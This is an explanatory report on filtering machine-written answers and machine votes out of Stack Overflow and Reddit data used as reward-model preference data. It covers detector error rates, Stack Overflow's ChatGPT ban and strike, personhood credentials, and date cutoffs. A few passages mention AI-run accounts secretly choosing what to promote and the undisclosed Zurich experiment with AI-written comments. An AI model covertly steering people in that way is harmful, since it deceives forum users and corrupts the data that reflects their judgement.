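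People can produce forum answers by giving a chatbot rough notes on a fix that worked for them. A detector does less harm to a preference dataset by missing one of these answers than by missing one that a chatbot invented.

Detectors can also miss text from models newer than those they were trained on. When Nakajima and Mizuno trained classifiers only on a company's earlier models, the classifiers caught at least 85% of the rewrites by 18 of 20 later models, but only 26.6% of GPT-5's and 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Updating a detector can make it worse at recognising text from older models. Classifiers trained on the GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

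A forum archive may contain answers from every popular chatbot since 2022, so a developer needs a detector that covers them all. Nakajima and Mizuno first ran 23 classifiers, one for each model, and flagged a text if any of them did. This caught nearly every machine rewrite but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single classifier trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but missed a third of the rewrites by one model, Muse-Glimmer. The best compromise was to run all 23 classifiers with stricter thresholds. This caught 99.3% of the typical model's rewrites and missed one in six of Muse-Glimmer's, with about as few false flags as the single classifier. The dates on forum posts should help, because an answer from 2023 can't come from a 2026 model and needs checking only against models released by then.

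Most of these tests used texts longer than typical forum posts. Desai and colleagues' documents averaged 751 words. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) cut essays of about 300 words to as few as 50, and every detector got worse as the text got shorter. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) found the same pattern in Reddit and Telegram posts, and also found that larger models' posts were harder to recognise. Subject and tone also matter. *CrisisFake* (2026) warns that cues that work on essays or news may be weak or even reversed in short posts about a disaster.

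In a policy for its moderators, Stack Exchange (2023) cited research in which older detectors misclassified roughly 45% to 80% of non-native English speakers' writing as machine-written. The best current detectors must have a much lower error rate for these writers, unless they wrote almost none of Desai and colleagues' 9,687 human texts. But the rate could still be higher for them than the very low average, so a developer would need to check non-native speakers' answers separately.

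The false positive rate also depends on which labels a developer acts on. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays written before ChatGPT. Both rarely labelled an essay "AI", but their false positive rates were much higher when "mixed" labels also counted. A developer who also wants to remove AI-edited answers will therefore lose more human-written ones.

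### Filtering a million answers

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 answers, 5% of them machine-written, and a detector that catches 90% of machine-written answers and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. The detector removes 45,000 of the 50,000 machine-written answers and 9,500 of the 950,000 human ones. Of the 945,500 answers left, 5,000 (about 0.5%) are machine-written.

If people edit their chatbots' answers and the detection rate falls to 50%, 25,000 machine-written answers remain, about 2.6% of the total. The developer still loses 9,500 human answers, and gets about half the benefit. The last two rows of this table use error rates from the recent tests:

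| Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate | Human answers lost | Machine-written share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 90% | 1% | 9,500 | 0.5% |
| Example, edited answers | 50% | 1% | 9,500 | 2.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, fully AI text | 97% | 0.01% | 95 | 0.2% |
| Pangram 3.3.2, Muse-Glimmer rewrites | 20% | 0.02% | 190 | 4.0% |

With current commercial detectors, the main risk is therefore leaving machine-written answers in. False positives are a bigger problem with cheaper detectors, especially on a site with little machine-written text. If only 1% of the million answers were machine-written, the first detector would remove 9,000 of them along with 9,900 human answers, so just over half of the deleted answers would be human.

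A detector is most likely to flag human answers that resemble a chatbot's, which may include the clearest and best organised. The 1% of human answers lost are therefore probably not a random sample. If they were, losing them would hardly matter. Suppose a tenth of human answers are highly polished and account for 80% of the false flags. The filter would then delete 8% of the polished answers and only 0.2% of the rest.

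When a detector removes polished human posts, fewer pairs remain that show how people judge such writing, including cases where a polished answer lost to a rougher but correct one. This doesn't automatically teach a reward model to dislike polish. The filter doesn't use the votes, so the labels on the remaining pairs are as accurate as before.

A developer can limit this loss by keeping the flagged answers and training two reward models, one with them and one without. If the two models give new answers similar scores, the contamination probably matters little. If the scores differ, the developer can have people check a sample of those answers. The developer can also repeat the filtering when detectors improve, while a moderator can't as easily revisit a suspension.

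### Must detection fail as models improve?

Sadasivan and colleagues argued in 2023 that it would become increasingly difficult. Their argument uses the total variation distance between human and machine-written text. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of texts. It is 0 if they write identically and 1 if no text could come from both. For any detector,

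$$\text{detection rate} \le \text{false positive rate} + \text{distance}$$

A detection rate of 90% with a false positive rate of 1% therefore requires a distance of at least 0.89. If the distance were 0.2, a detector with that false positive rate could catch at most 21% of machine-written texts. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated the distance for four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, and found that the larger versions were closer to human web text. They expected the trend to continue with better models.

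*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) accepts the formula but points out that it covers one text at a time. If a detector can examine many texts from the same source, the distance between the human and machine-written collections approaches 1, provided that the two kinds of text differ at all. For example, a test that is right about 60% of single posts would be right about 98% of accounts if it took the majority verdict on 101 independent posts. The detector needs more posts as machine-written text gets closer to human text. In the paper's result, halving the distance between single posts roughly quadruples the number needed.

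This helps with a busy account that posts only chatbot text. It helps less with someone who uses a chatbot for only some answers, and it doesn't help with someone who posts a single answer. A long answer provides more evidence than a short one, but *Who Wrote This?* (2026) notes that more text doesn't guarantee the error will shrink to zero.

The two results are compatible, so the disagreement is about how closely models will come to write like people. So far, the most popular chatbots have not come very close. By the formula, a 97% detection rate with almost no false positives means the distance for Desai and colleagues' texts was at least about 0.97, even though the models were far more capable than GPT-2. A likely reason is that companies train chatbots to be helpful assistants rather than to imitate forum users, which gives them a recognisable style.

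Someone who does train a model to imitate those people can get much closer. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, created 505,159 social media posts with a range of models. Detectors did well when they had access to the models, but much worse when the posts came from a private model tuned on social media posts. This is closer to the situation Sadasivan and colleagues feared, though most people who paste a chatbot's answer into a forum won't tune a model first.

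Text that one detector misses may still be detectable. Pangram missed about four in five of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, but a classifier trained on Muse-Glimmer rewrites caught 97.4% of them. The rewrites still differed from human writing in ways that Pangram's detector had not learned. So far, keeping detectors up to date has been a more pressing problem than the theoretical limit on detection.

### Stack Overflow's ban and the moderators' strike

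Stack Overflow's moderators banned ChatGPT answers on 5 December 2022, five days after the chatbot's release. Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) explains that the answers were often wrong but looked plausible, and that people could produce them faster than volunteers with the necessary expertise could check them. The few moderators on duty that weekend called the ban temporary because they didn't think they had the right to impose a permanent one. The ban was still in force in July 2026, and it covers using AI to write or reword an answer.

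On 29 May 2023, the company privately told moderators to stop using detectors and stop suspending people for AI-generated content in general. Its staff had tested several detectors on posts from before ChatGPT, and the detectors misclassified 32% of them, give or take 6 points. Requiring several detectors to agree lowered this to about 12%. In the example above, a false positive rate of 32% would mean deleting 304,000 human answers.

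The company also believed the detectors were biased. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for using ChatGPT as their share of activity would predict, users in India 1.75 times as many, and users in the United States 0.6 times as many. One commenter objected that people in some countries might use ChatGPT more. The suspension figures alone can't show which explanation is right.

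Under the new policy, moderators could act only if the author freely admitted using ChatGPT or had left an obvious trace, such as a mention of its knowledge cutoff. The policy ruled out writing style and moderators' own judgement as evidence. These restrictions went much further than the test results justified. The tests showed that the detectors were unreliable, not that moderators were usually wrong. One moderator said that they mostly didn't use detectors anyway, because they knew how poor the tools were.

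Moderators went on strike on 5 June, arguing that the policy allowed nearly all AI-generated answers to stay up. The company told Gizmodo that 11% of the network's moderators had stopped work, and later told IT Brew 22%. In early August the two sides agreed that moderators could remove a post if it showed one strong sign of AI use or several weaker ones. They kept the list of signs secret, and the strike ended on 7 August.

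Moderators had therefore already filtered much of the Stack Overflow archive that dataset builders use, though not evenly. From the end of May to the beginning of August 2023, they could remove very few answers for being machine-written, so answers from those two months are worth checking more carefully. The dispute also did lasting damage to the community that supplies the data. *Productivity gain, community strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) treats the strike and users' vandalism of content on the site as signs of a fractured community.

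Detectors are much better now than the ones Stack Overflow tested. The best might meet the company's standard for false positives, at least on long answers. But the site also bans answers that AI has only reworded, and detectors still miss many of those.

### Votes have no text to check

Deleting machine-written answers leaves machine votes on the remaining answers in place. A text detector can't identify those votes, but an account's voting history might, because many votes provide more evidence than one, just as many posts do. For example, if two unrelated accounts voted on the same 20 pairs of answers, and readers were evenly divided on each pair, the accounts would agree on all 20 about once in a million times.

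A platform can search its logs for accounts with matching votes, but some matches will be innocent. A large site has so many pairs of accounts that a few will match by chance, and people with similar expertise will often agree. Two strangers who follow the same AI assistant's advice could also match as closely as two bots run by one vote seller. Only the platform can make these comparisons, so a developer who downloads vote totals has to rely on it to remove suspicious votes first.

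## Can platforms establish that a person wrote or voted?

A platform can check that an account belongs to a real person, and some checks can also stop that person from opening a second account. But these checks, known as proof of personhood, don't show who wrote a post or chose a vote. They therefore work much better against a vote seller with thousands of accounts than against someone who lets an AI assistant choose their votes.

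### What each check shows

The lightest check is a passkey, which replaces a password. The user's device creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and gives the site the other. When the site sends a random number, the device signs it with the secret key, usually after the user unlocks the device with a face, fingerprint or PIN. In Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* (2026), Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, argues that Face ID and Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint checks, require someone to be physically there. Reddit claims less in its own policy, quoted in Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non human accounts*, which says a passkey shows only that "a human probably did something".

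Passkeys don't limit how many votes a person can cast, because one person can set them up for a hundred accounts. A commenter in Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) says a bot could also use a passkey, since it is only a pair of cryptographic keys. A site could accept only passkeys from approved manufacturers, but the commenter doubts that this would work well.

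Requiring identity documents can limit people to one account each, but it reveals who those people are. The documents are also easier to fake than they used to be. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) notes that AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a driving licence, and that criminals can buy photos of real people holding their passports.

World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, issues World ID, which aims to establish that someone is a unique person without asking for a name. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes the Orb, a sphere that photographs a person's face and irises to confirm this before World issues the ID. According to Semafor's *Reddit considers iris scanning orb developed by a Sam Altman startup*, World stores the ID in encrypted form on the user's phone and splits the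 iris data between several servers, so a thief would have to break into all of them. People can also get a World ID without visiting an Orb, but that version does less.

| Check | Limits accounts per person? | Who learns the person's identity? |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey | No | Nobody |
| Identity document | Yes, unless forged | The company that checks it |
| World ID with Orb scan | Yes | Nobody learns a name, but World scans the irises |
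| Personhood credential | Yes, for each issuer | Possibly the issuer, but not the forum |

### Personhood credentials, step by step

Adler and 31 co-authors, from organisations including OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, proposed the last kind of check in the table. Their starting point is that AI can't pass as a person offline and can't break modern cryptography. A personhood credential combines an offline check with a cryptographic proof:

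1. A person applies to an issuer, such as a government office that already holds tax numbers. The issuer checks that the applicant is real and hasn't already received a credential from it.
2. The issuer gives the person a digital credential, which they keep on their phone.
3. When the person joins a forum, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a mathematical demonstration that a statement is true, here "I hold a valid credential", which reveals nothing else.
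4. The phone also gives the forum a pseudonym that works only there. If someone has already used the credential on that forum, the forum can refuse a second account.
5. The credential expires, or its holder has to confirm it from time to time, which makes stolen and sold credentials less useful.

The pseudonym lets a forum limit each person to one account without identifying anyone. The phone can create it by feeding a secret number stored on the phone and the forum's name into a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on Reddit and an unrelated one on Stack Overflow. If the phone picks the secret and the issuer never sees it, the issuer and the forum can't work out who the person is even by pooling their records. A forum can also keep out someone it has banned, because any new account would have the same pseudonym.

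Adler and colleagues want several issuers to compete, because a single issuer would have too much power over who can take part online. But a person could then hold several credentials. If a forum accepts four issuers and allows three accounts per credential, one person can have 12 accounts. That limit would be tolerable for stopping spam, but 12 votes would be enough to reverse most rankings on Stack Exchange, where most answers have fewer than ten upvotes. A forum whose votes are used as preference data would therefore need a stricter limit than one that only has to reduce spam.

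### Reddit's policy of March 2026

Reddit chose to check only the accounts it suspects. According to PPC Land (2026), Huffman's policy post of 25 March 2026 had four parts: labels for permitted bots, continued removal of harmful ones, checks on suspicious accounts, and easier ways for users to report bots.

The labels are the most useful part for anyone building a dataset. Since 31 March, profiles of declared or identified bots have carried the label "App", or "Developer Platform App" if the bot runs on Reddit's own system for developers, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Dataset builders can exclude these accounts' comments without using a detector. But the label applies to the account, not to each action. Huffman acknowledged that a moderator who runs a script for routine tasks might receive one even if they write every comment and cast every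 vote by hand. Reddit encourages such people to open a separate account for automation.

Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day, but PPC Land stresses that this figure predates the new policy. The removals haven't made accounts expensive. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) found new Reddit accounts on sale in November for 9.3 cents and upvotes for 2 cents, more than seven months after the announcement. At that price, replacing 100,000 accounts would cost about $9,300. These are the sellers' advertised prices, and Reddit may later cancel some of the votes, but an effective barrier to fake accounts should have raised prices.

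Reddit identifies suspicious accounts through signals such as how quickly they try to post. Its first checks used passkeys and Face ID, and it was still considering World ID, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Accounts that fail may face restrictions. Using AI to write posts doesn't break Reddit's site-wide rules, although each subreddit can ban it. Reddit CEO Steve Huffman says the aim is to make sure a live human is behind each account.

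The results reported since March are mostly counts of what Reddit removed, such as the daily spam figure in *Reddit reports more than 23M daily spam views* (Hutchinson, 2026). These counts don't show how many accounts Reddit asked for proof, how many failed, or how many of those belonged to real people. Without those numbers, we can't tell whether the checks work.

### Objections from users

Many Reddit users welcomed the labels but strongly opposed the checks. Several told Huffman that they would leave if Reddit made identity checks compulsory, whatever the technical safeguards. Reddit's users often discuss their health, debts or marriages because nobody knows who they are. Huffman answered that Reddit doesn't want their identities and prefers outside services that would tell it only whether an account had passed the check.

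Other users worried about mistakes. One said she lost her Instagram account after it was wrongly flagged as automated, and couldn't recover it even after submitting videos of herself. Reddit also planned to count user reports, including comments that call somebody a bot, as evidence that an account is automated. A group could therefore report people it disagreed with until Reddit required them to prove they were human. PPC Land notes that Huffman's post gave no specific safeguards against this.

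Britain's age checks offer some evidence of how such systems work in practice. Since July 2025, British users have had to submit an identity document or a selfie to a company called Persona to see adult material on Reddit, according to FIDO Alliance's *Reddit implements mandatory ID verification for UK users*. The digital rights group EFF, which opposes age-check laws, reports that the checks locked some users out and repeatedly asked others for ID. These checks verify age, not whether each account belongs to a different person, but a voting check could fail in similar ways.

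Stricter checks could also make the pool of voters less representative. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World has struggled to get ordinary internet users to sign up. If a developer counted only votes from people with an Orb-verified ID, the data would contain fewer fake votes but over-represent people comfortable having their eyes scanned. Their taste in answers may differ from other people's in unknown ways.

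### A verified account can still cast machine votes

A person who upvotes whatever an assistant recommends can pass every check in the table above, even though software chose the vote. Stack Overflow for Agents has the same limitation, since each agent has a human owner but that owner may not have chosen any of its votes.

Adler and colleagues recognise this limit. They give the example of AI-run accounts that repost only what people wrote. Such accounts contain no machine-written text to find, but an AI is secretly deciding what to promote, as it would be if it voted. The researchers also expect some people to verify an account and then hand it to an AI agent. They claim that credentials limit the scale of deception because each person has only a few accounts to hand over.

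The moderators of r/changemyview learned of the University of Zurich's undisclosed experiment with AI-written comments only when the researchers told them. Novaknown argues that the accounts would have passed Reddit's new check, because a researcher ran each one and Reddit allows AI writing. This is true if the check uses passkeys. A limit of one account per person would have made the experiment harder, because the researchers would have needed a different volunteer for each invented identity, but a single researcher could still have posted AI-written comments from one account.

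### Can anything close the gap?

A signed record of the writing process would be the most direct evidence of authorship. The forum's text editor would log each insertion, deletion and paste, then sign the log so that nobody could change it later. Stack Overflow's count of saved drafts in 2023 was a crude version of this. A full log would distinguish an answer written over 20 minutes from one pasted in all at once. But a person can retype a chatbot's answer, and a program can imitate typing, including pauses and corrections. The log would also expose sentences the writer chose not to publish.

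Such a record might be more useful for honest writers. Someone who drafts an answer and then asks a chatbot to tidy the English could let the forum keep both versions. A developer would then know that the chatbot had only edited the English in a person's answer, which is hard to establish with a detector.

A site could ask for a face or fingerprint scan with each vote. This would stop most agents from voting unattended, but it would make a one-click action tedious, and a person following an assistant's advice would still pass the check.

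Limits on voting rates are more effective if each person has only one account. Reversing a label decided by one vote takes two votes, so if a forum allows 30 votes a day, one account can reverse up to 15 such labels a day and a seller with 1,000 accounts can reverse 15,000. If the forum also enforces one account per person, the seller needs 1,000 willing people, and paying them would cost far more than 9.3 cents each. The limit does not restrict a million ordinary users who each cast three votes a day on the advice of the same assistant.

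Weighting votes by past judgement is a more ambitious idea. If voters choose between two answers and make independent mistakes, the best weight for a voter who is right with probability *p* is

$$w = \ln\left(\frac{p}{1 - p}\right)$$

A voter who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% voter outweighs five 60% voters. The forum could estimate *p* by comparing people's past votes with facts established later, such as whether the code in an answer ran.

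This would make the votes more accurate, but no more likely to reflect human judgement. A good assistant may be right more often than most people, so those who copy its votes would gain influence. If 100 accounts copy an assistant that is right 90% of the time, the formula gives them a combined weight of 220, although together they provide no more information than one voter. Weighting also fails on questions of taste, because no later outcome shows who was right. Scoring voters by how often they agree with the majority would penalise unusual preferences and reward accounts that all follow the same software. A good record can also be bought, and the vote seller that Novaknown examined already advertises votes from accounts that are at least six months old and have karma.

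Each of these measures makes some kind of cheating harder, but none of them lets a forum determine whether a willing person with one account used their own judgement. The forum would have to rely on people's honesty for that, or give them a reason to care about the result.

### What moderators add

Human moderators know their subject and their regular contributors, so they can use evidence that no account check collects. On r/AskHistorians, moderators remove jokes, bare links, short replies and anything else that isn't an in-depth answer. Gilbert explains that early comments have an advantage in votes, so the team removes quick replies to leave room for experts, who take longer. The team treats AI-generated answers the same way, as fast text that takes attention from better work.

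This standard has an advantage over detection because moderators can remove a shallow answer whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. It helps less with a polished chatbot answer whose faults only a specialist can spot. Gilbert writes that the moderators used to spend their time judging whether writers were experts and now also have to judge whether they are human. Moderators on other forums have relied on signs such as a sudden change in a user's English or in the range of subjects they write about.

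Volunteers do this work. Gilbert calls it stressful, unsupported and "profoundly un-fun", and says it leaves less time for reviewing the history itself. Researchers at Cornell University heard similar complaints when they interviewed 15 moderators who together oversaw more than 100 subreddits. In *Forget AI slop. We're entering our generative smog era*, Boran (2026) summarises the moderators' "triple threat": worse content, disrupted relations between members, and rules too hard to enforce at scale. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common these problems are across Reddit.

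False accusations of using AI also do harm. According to Gilbert, they often fall on people learning English, especially those from former Commonwealth countries, and on people with disabilities. The r/AskHistorians team deletes public accusations, allows some uses of AI and hears appeals, yet people it wrongly flagged have still withdrawn from the community. A preference dataset then loses both their future answers and their votes.

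Moderators can do little about machine votes, because Reddit doesn't show them who voted. They can delete a suspicious comment, but if automated votes have raised one honest comment above another, they have no evidence of it.

### What a dataset builder would need

A developer who wanted to check a forum's labels for machine votes would need at least these records from the platform:

| Record | Use |
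|---|---|
| Time of each vote | Finding sudden bursts, and working out what scores the voter could already see |
| A random code for each voter | Finding accounts that vote together, and limiting any one account's influence |
| Account checks, with type and date | Comparing the choices of checked and unchecked accounts |
| Bot labels | Leaving out declared automation |
| Removed votes and posts, with reasons | Testing whether a new filter finds what the platform found |

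Public data contain little evidence of whether a person cast a vote. Stack Exchange's public archive gives the date of each vote but omits the time of day and, for ordinary upvotes and downvotes, the voter. Reddit's public interface gives a comment's score but not the individual votes. A developer can calculate net votes from these sources but can't find two accounts that always vote together.

Leaving voters out protects their privacy. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov studied film ratings that Netflix had released without names. They found that eight ratings with approximate dates were enough to single out 99% of the subscribers in the data, even if two of the ratings were wrong. A list of somebody's votes on legal or medical questions could reveal far more than their taste in films.

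Platforms could avoid much of this risk by releasing separate totals instead of individual votes. For an answer with 14 upvotes, Reddit might report that nine came from accounts that had passed a one-per-person check and five from accounts it had never checked. Developers could then see whether the two groups preferred the same answers. Very small totals, which are common on Stack Exchange, might still expose someone, so the platform would have to combine or hide some of them.

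Licensing deals could provide more than the public data do. Google and OpenAI both pay for Reddit's content, and Novaknown cites a reported price of $60 million a year for Google's deal. When the companies announced the deals in 2024, they described access to Reddit's data interface, which supplies posts, comments and scores. They may have agreed on more in private. Reddit (2026) told investors in July that customers use its data for initial training, search and post-training, the stage at which developers tune a language model's behaviour. Developers use preference data at that stage, so some buyers have an obvious use for better vote records.

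Reddit has some reason to supply proof that people cast its votes, because that would make its data more valuable. The timing also favours buyers, since an analyst on the July call expected some licences to come up for renewal in early 2027. Huffman said that Reddit wanted to get as much value from the deals as possible, and selling a premium dataset with checked votes would be one way to do so.

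But Reddit earns far more from advertising, which brought in $762 million in the second quarter of 2026, while all other revenue, including licensing, came to $43 million. Publishing detailed vote records could worry advertisers and help vote sellers learn what Reddit's filters miss, and it would be hard to reconcile with Reddit's privacy promises. Reddit is therefore more likely to give such records to a few paying customers under contract than to publish them.

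Rijo (2026), in *Reddit plans to make logins the norm*, reports that about 60% of Reddit's daily visitors in the second quarter were not logged in, and that the company wants most browsing to happen through accounts. This could make it harder for outside researchers without a licence to collect the comments and scores that datasets such as SHP rely on. It won't make votes more trustworthy, because voting already requires an account.

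## Is it enough to use only data from before a cutoff date?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A developer who keeps only what people posted before that day avoids nearly all machine-written answers, without a detector or a platform's help. The cutoff does not rule out fake votes, because people were running simple vote bots long before 2022.

The date of posting is not enough, though, because old answers keep changing. Someone can rewrite an answer from 2015 today, perhaps with a chatbot, and readers can still vote on it. The cutoff has to apply to three dates:

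- the post: leave out answers posted after the cutoff
- the last edit: if anyone has edited the answer since, go back to the last version from before the cutoff
- the votes: count only those cast before the cutoff

SHP requires questions to have been posted before 2023, a cutoff one month after ChatGPT's release, but it doesn't restrict when posts were edited or voted on. This probably did little harm, because Stanford had finished collecting the data by early 2023. Applied to data downloaded in 2026, the same rule would let in more than three years of later edits and votes.

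### A pair whose label changes

Suppose someone asked a programming question in 2019 and got two answers, A and B. In March 2024, the person who wrote B used a chatbot to rewrite it, adding headings and a second solution.

| Net votes | Answer A (2019) | Answer B (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 30 November 2022 | 9 − 1 = 8 | 6 − 0 = 6 |
| Since then | 1 − 2 = −1 | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| Total today | 7 | 11 |

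Both answers were posted before the cutoff, so a filter on posting date keeps the pair, with B as the winner and B's text from 2024. Restoring B's original text but keeping the later votes creates a new error, because some of B's five new votes were probably for the rewritten version. If the cutoff is applied to all three dates, A wins by 8 to 6 under the rule Wang and colleagues used. The Anthropic rule drops the pair, because 6 and 8 votes both give a rounded score of 3.

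The label that favors A may not be the better one. The people who upvoted B may have been right, either because the rewrite improved B or because a new version of the software broke A. The cutoff discards their votes along with any cast by machines, so the label records what people thought of these two texts in 2022.

### What the archives record

Stack Exchange has published an anonymised copy of its users' posts and votes, called the data dump, since 2009. According to the database company ClickHouse, the Stack Overflow data includes a creation date and a last-edit date for each post, a date for each vote, and a separate history table with the dated text of revisions. A developer can therefore apply a cutoff to posts, revisions and votes. Vote dates don't include a time of day, but the day is precise enough for a cutoff.

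The reconstruction isn't exact, because a recent dump leaves out deleted posts and their votes, as well as votes that people withdrew or the site cancelled. Starting from an old copy is simpler. Brent Ozar's *Download the Current Stack Overflow Database for Free (2022-06)* (2022) offers the June 2022 dump, with 56 million posts, 230 million votes and 150 million history rows. Everything in it is at least five months older than ChatGPT, so no reconstruction is needed. It lacks the questions from those five months, about 2% of the site's total.

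Ready-made datasets can be harder to filter by date because their makers often drop the dates. The sample record in a collection by raj2708, made from the March 2026 dump, has one total score per answer and no vote dates. It keeps each answer's ID, so a developer could look up the missing dates in the dump.

Reddit archives store only one score per comment, recorded when a program fetched it, so nobody can subtract the later votes. But the fetch date can replace all three dates in the rule. If an archive fetched a comment in 2021, the comment's text, edits and votes all date from 2021 or earlier. Pushshift, for years the main Reddit archive, included this date in most records of its 2015 release, which covers about 1.65 billion comments. It also marked comments that were already closed to voting. A developer who downloads the same comments from Reddit today gets their current text and scores.

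An archive can also fetch a comment before most readers have voted. Arctic Shift, Pushshift's successor, waits 36 hours, according to Context7's *Arctic Shift*. That is probably long enough for most purposes. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015) found that a Reddit post's score after 48 hours was very close to its score a few months later. But the study looked only at posts, and a change that is trivial for a popular post could reverse a narrow lead between two comments.

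### How much survives

A cutoff would remove very little of Stack Overflow's data. ClickHouse's copy, which runs to April 2024, contains 59.8 million posts and 239 million votes, about 4 million more posts and 9 million more votes than Brent Ozar's copy from June 2022. The new votes make up about 4% of the later total, or somewhat more if the site deleted old votes in the meantime. PPC Land's yearly counts imply that users have posted about 1.3 million questions since the start of 2023, out of roughly 24 million.

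About 94% of the site's questions therefore predate ChatGPT. If the same share applies to the 15 million pairs that Wang and colleagues collected, about 14 million would remain. On tests with flawed answers, each doubling of their data cut the loss by about the same proportion, so using 14 million pairs instead of 15 million would sacrifice only about a tenth of the improvement from one doubling. Doubling the archive with new pairs would take almost 2,000 years at 600 a month, which is probably the most that Stack Overflow produces.

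Trimming the data much further may leave too few pairs. When Wang and colleagues had trained their largest model on about 12.6 million pairs, its training loss suddenly dropped and its gradients, which determine how training adjusts the model, spiked. They call this a "moment of epiphany" and think the model had found a more general representation of preference. A developer who kept only votes from before 2018, for example, might not have enough pairs to reach that point. But Wang and colleagues describe it in a single training run, so the number of pairs may not apply to other runs.

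A cutoff removes far more of Reddit's data. Hugging Face's *Arctic Shift Reddit Archive* lists the compressed size of each month's comments up to February 2026. The files from before December 2022 total about 1.3 of 2.6 terabytes, or 52%. File size is only a rough guide to the number of comments, and the pre-cutoff share shrinks every month as Reddit grows. Still, half of Reddit is far more than anyone has used for preference data, since SHP, for example, contains only 385,000 pairs.

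The pre-cutoff data from the two sites also differ in age. Stack Overflow's busiest years, 2013 to 2017, account for over 40% of its questions. More than half of Reddit's pre-cutoff comment data were written in 2020 or later. The Reddit archive is therefore more recent, but it leans heavily towards what people were discussing during the pandemic.

### How quickly does the data go out of date?

Programming answers can go out of date when the software changes. ClickHouse counts about 1 million Stack Overflow questions about jQuery, making it one of the ten most common subjects on the site. Many programmers have since stopped using jQuery, which is a tool for building web pages.

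In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (2019), Haoxiang Zhang and colleagues examined answers that readers had identified as obsolete. Only about a fifth of them were ever updated. 58% were probably already obsolete when they were posted, so even a recent dataset would contain many such answers. The study doesn't show what share of all answers is obsolete.

Votes make this worse because they don't expire. The command `print "hello"` works in Python 2 but causes an error in Python 3, and support for Python 2 ended in January 2020. An answer from 2010 that uses the old form may have hundreds of upvotes, while a correct answer from 2019 has only a few dozen. In 2022 Stack Overflow began offering a "trending" order for answers, which gives recent votes more weight. A cutoff instead removes the recent votes that might have put the newer answer ahead.

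Cornelißen points out that readers' comments on old threads often include warnings such as "no longer works from version 3". A developer could search for these warnings and drop the affected pairs. The cutoff doesn't need to apply to the comments, because a warning from 2025 is just as useful as one from 2021.

General judgement seems to last longer. Fein and colleagues trained reward models on stories from before 2023, and the models still predicted votes on later stories fairly well. Most of the pairs that Wang and colleagues used were probably several years old, yet reward models trained on them could spot errors in answers written by much newer chatbots. Neither team tested the same reward model on older votes, so we can't tell how much accuracy, if any, it had lost over time.

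Anyone with the Stack Exchange dump could measure that by training a reward model on votes cast up to 2014 and testing it separately on the votes from each year between 2015 and 2022. Chatbots couldn't have caused a decline in the model's accuracy over those years. Comparing fast-changing subjects, such as Android programming, with slow-changing ones would show how much of the decline came from new software and how much from changes in what readers like.

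Answers in some subjects hardly go out of date. A proof from 2012 is as valid now as it was then, and Wang and colleagues found that votes on mathematics alone can train a good general reward model. A developer who mostly wants general judgement could therefore take more pairs from mathematics and fewer from web programming.

Old pairs contain nothing about later tools and events, so votes from 2022 can't cover how to fix a library released in 2025. This matters less because a reward model starts out as an ordinary language model, which may already have been trained on the library's documentation. The pairs mostly need to teach it to prefer correct answers. But if the documentation is wrong or leaves out a common error, only someone who has run into the error can supply the missing knowledge, and an archive that ends before the library's release won't contain it.

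Changes in taste are harder to correct for. Hundreds of millions of people have become used to chatbots' long, orderly answers, and some may now prefer them to the terse style of 2014. If so, votes from before the cutoff misrepresent what these people want today, even though people cast all of them. Whether a developer should follow that change is partly a question of values, because chatbots helped cause it.

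### Who can still get the archives?

The Stack Exchange dump used to be easy to get. In *Stack Exchange CC Data Now Hosted by the Internet Archive* (2014), Stack Overflow promised a new dump every quarter, under a Creative Commons licence that lets people reuse the content if they give credit and share adaptations on the same terms. According to Mendhak's *We should probably start taking backups of Stack Overflow*, the company briefly stopped publishing it in 2023, then resumed after protests.

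In July 2024 Stack Exchange moved its data dump behind a login. Archive Team's *Stack Exchange* quotes the declaration that people must now accept, which limits the file to personal use and "projects that do not include training a large language model". That restriction probably covers most reward models, since developers build them from language models. The stated penalty for passing the file on for such training is losing access to future dumps, which would matter little to a developer who wants only old data.

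The company has also planted false entries in some dumps. Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025) says this began with the June 2025 dump, and links to a list of ways to filter the entries out. The volunteers behind that page found no sign of them in the December dump, which they re-published without the company's approval. By 2026 a similar copy of the March dump was on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. A copy from 2022 avoids the false entries, but a developer has to trust that it dates from 2022, and should compare it with at least one copy from another source.

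Reddit closed its data more abruptly. It announced a paid tier for its data interface in April 2023 and cut off Pushshift on 1 May, as Archive Team records. A week later Pushshift's existing archives went offline too, but other people were already sharing a copy that covers June 2005 to December 2022. In August 2025 Reddit said it would block the Internet Archive from saving almost anything except Reddit's homepage, because AI companies had been collecting Reddit posts from the archive (reported by The Verge, quoted in Willison, 2025).

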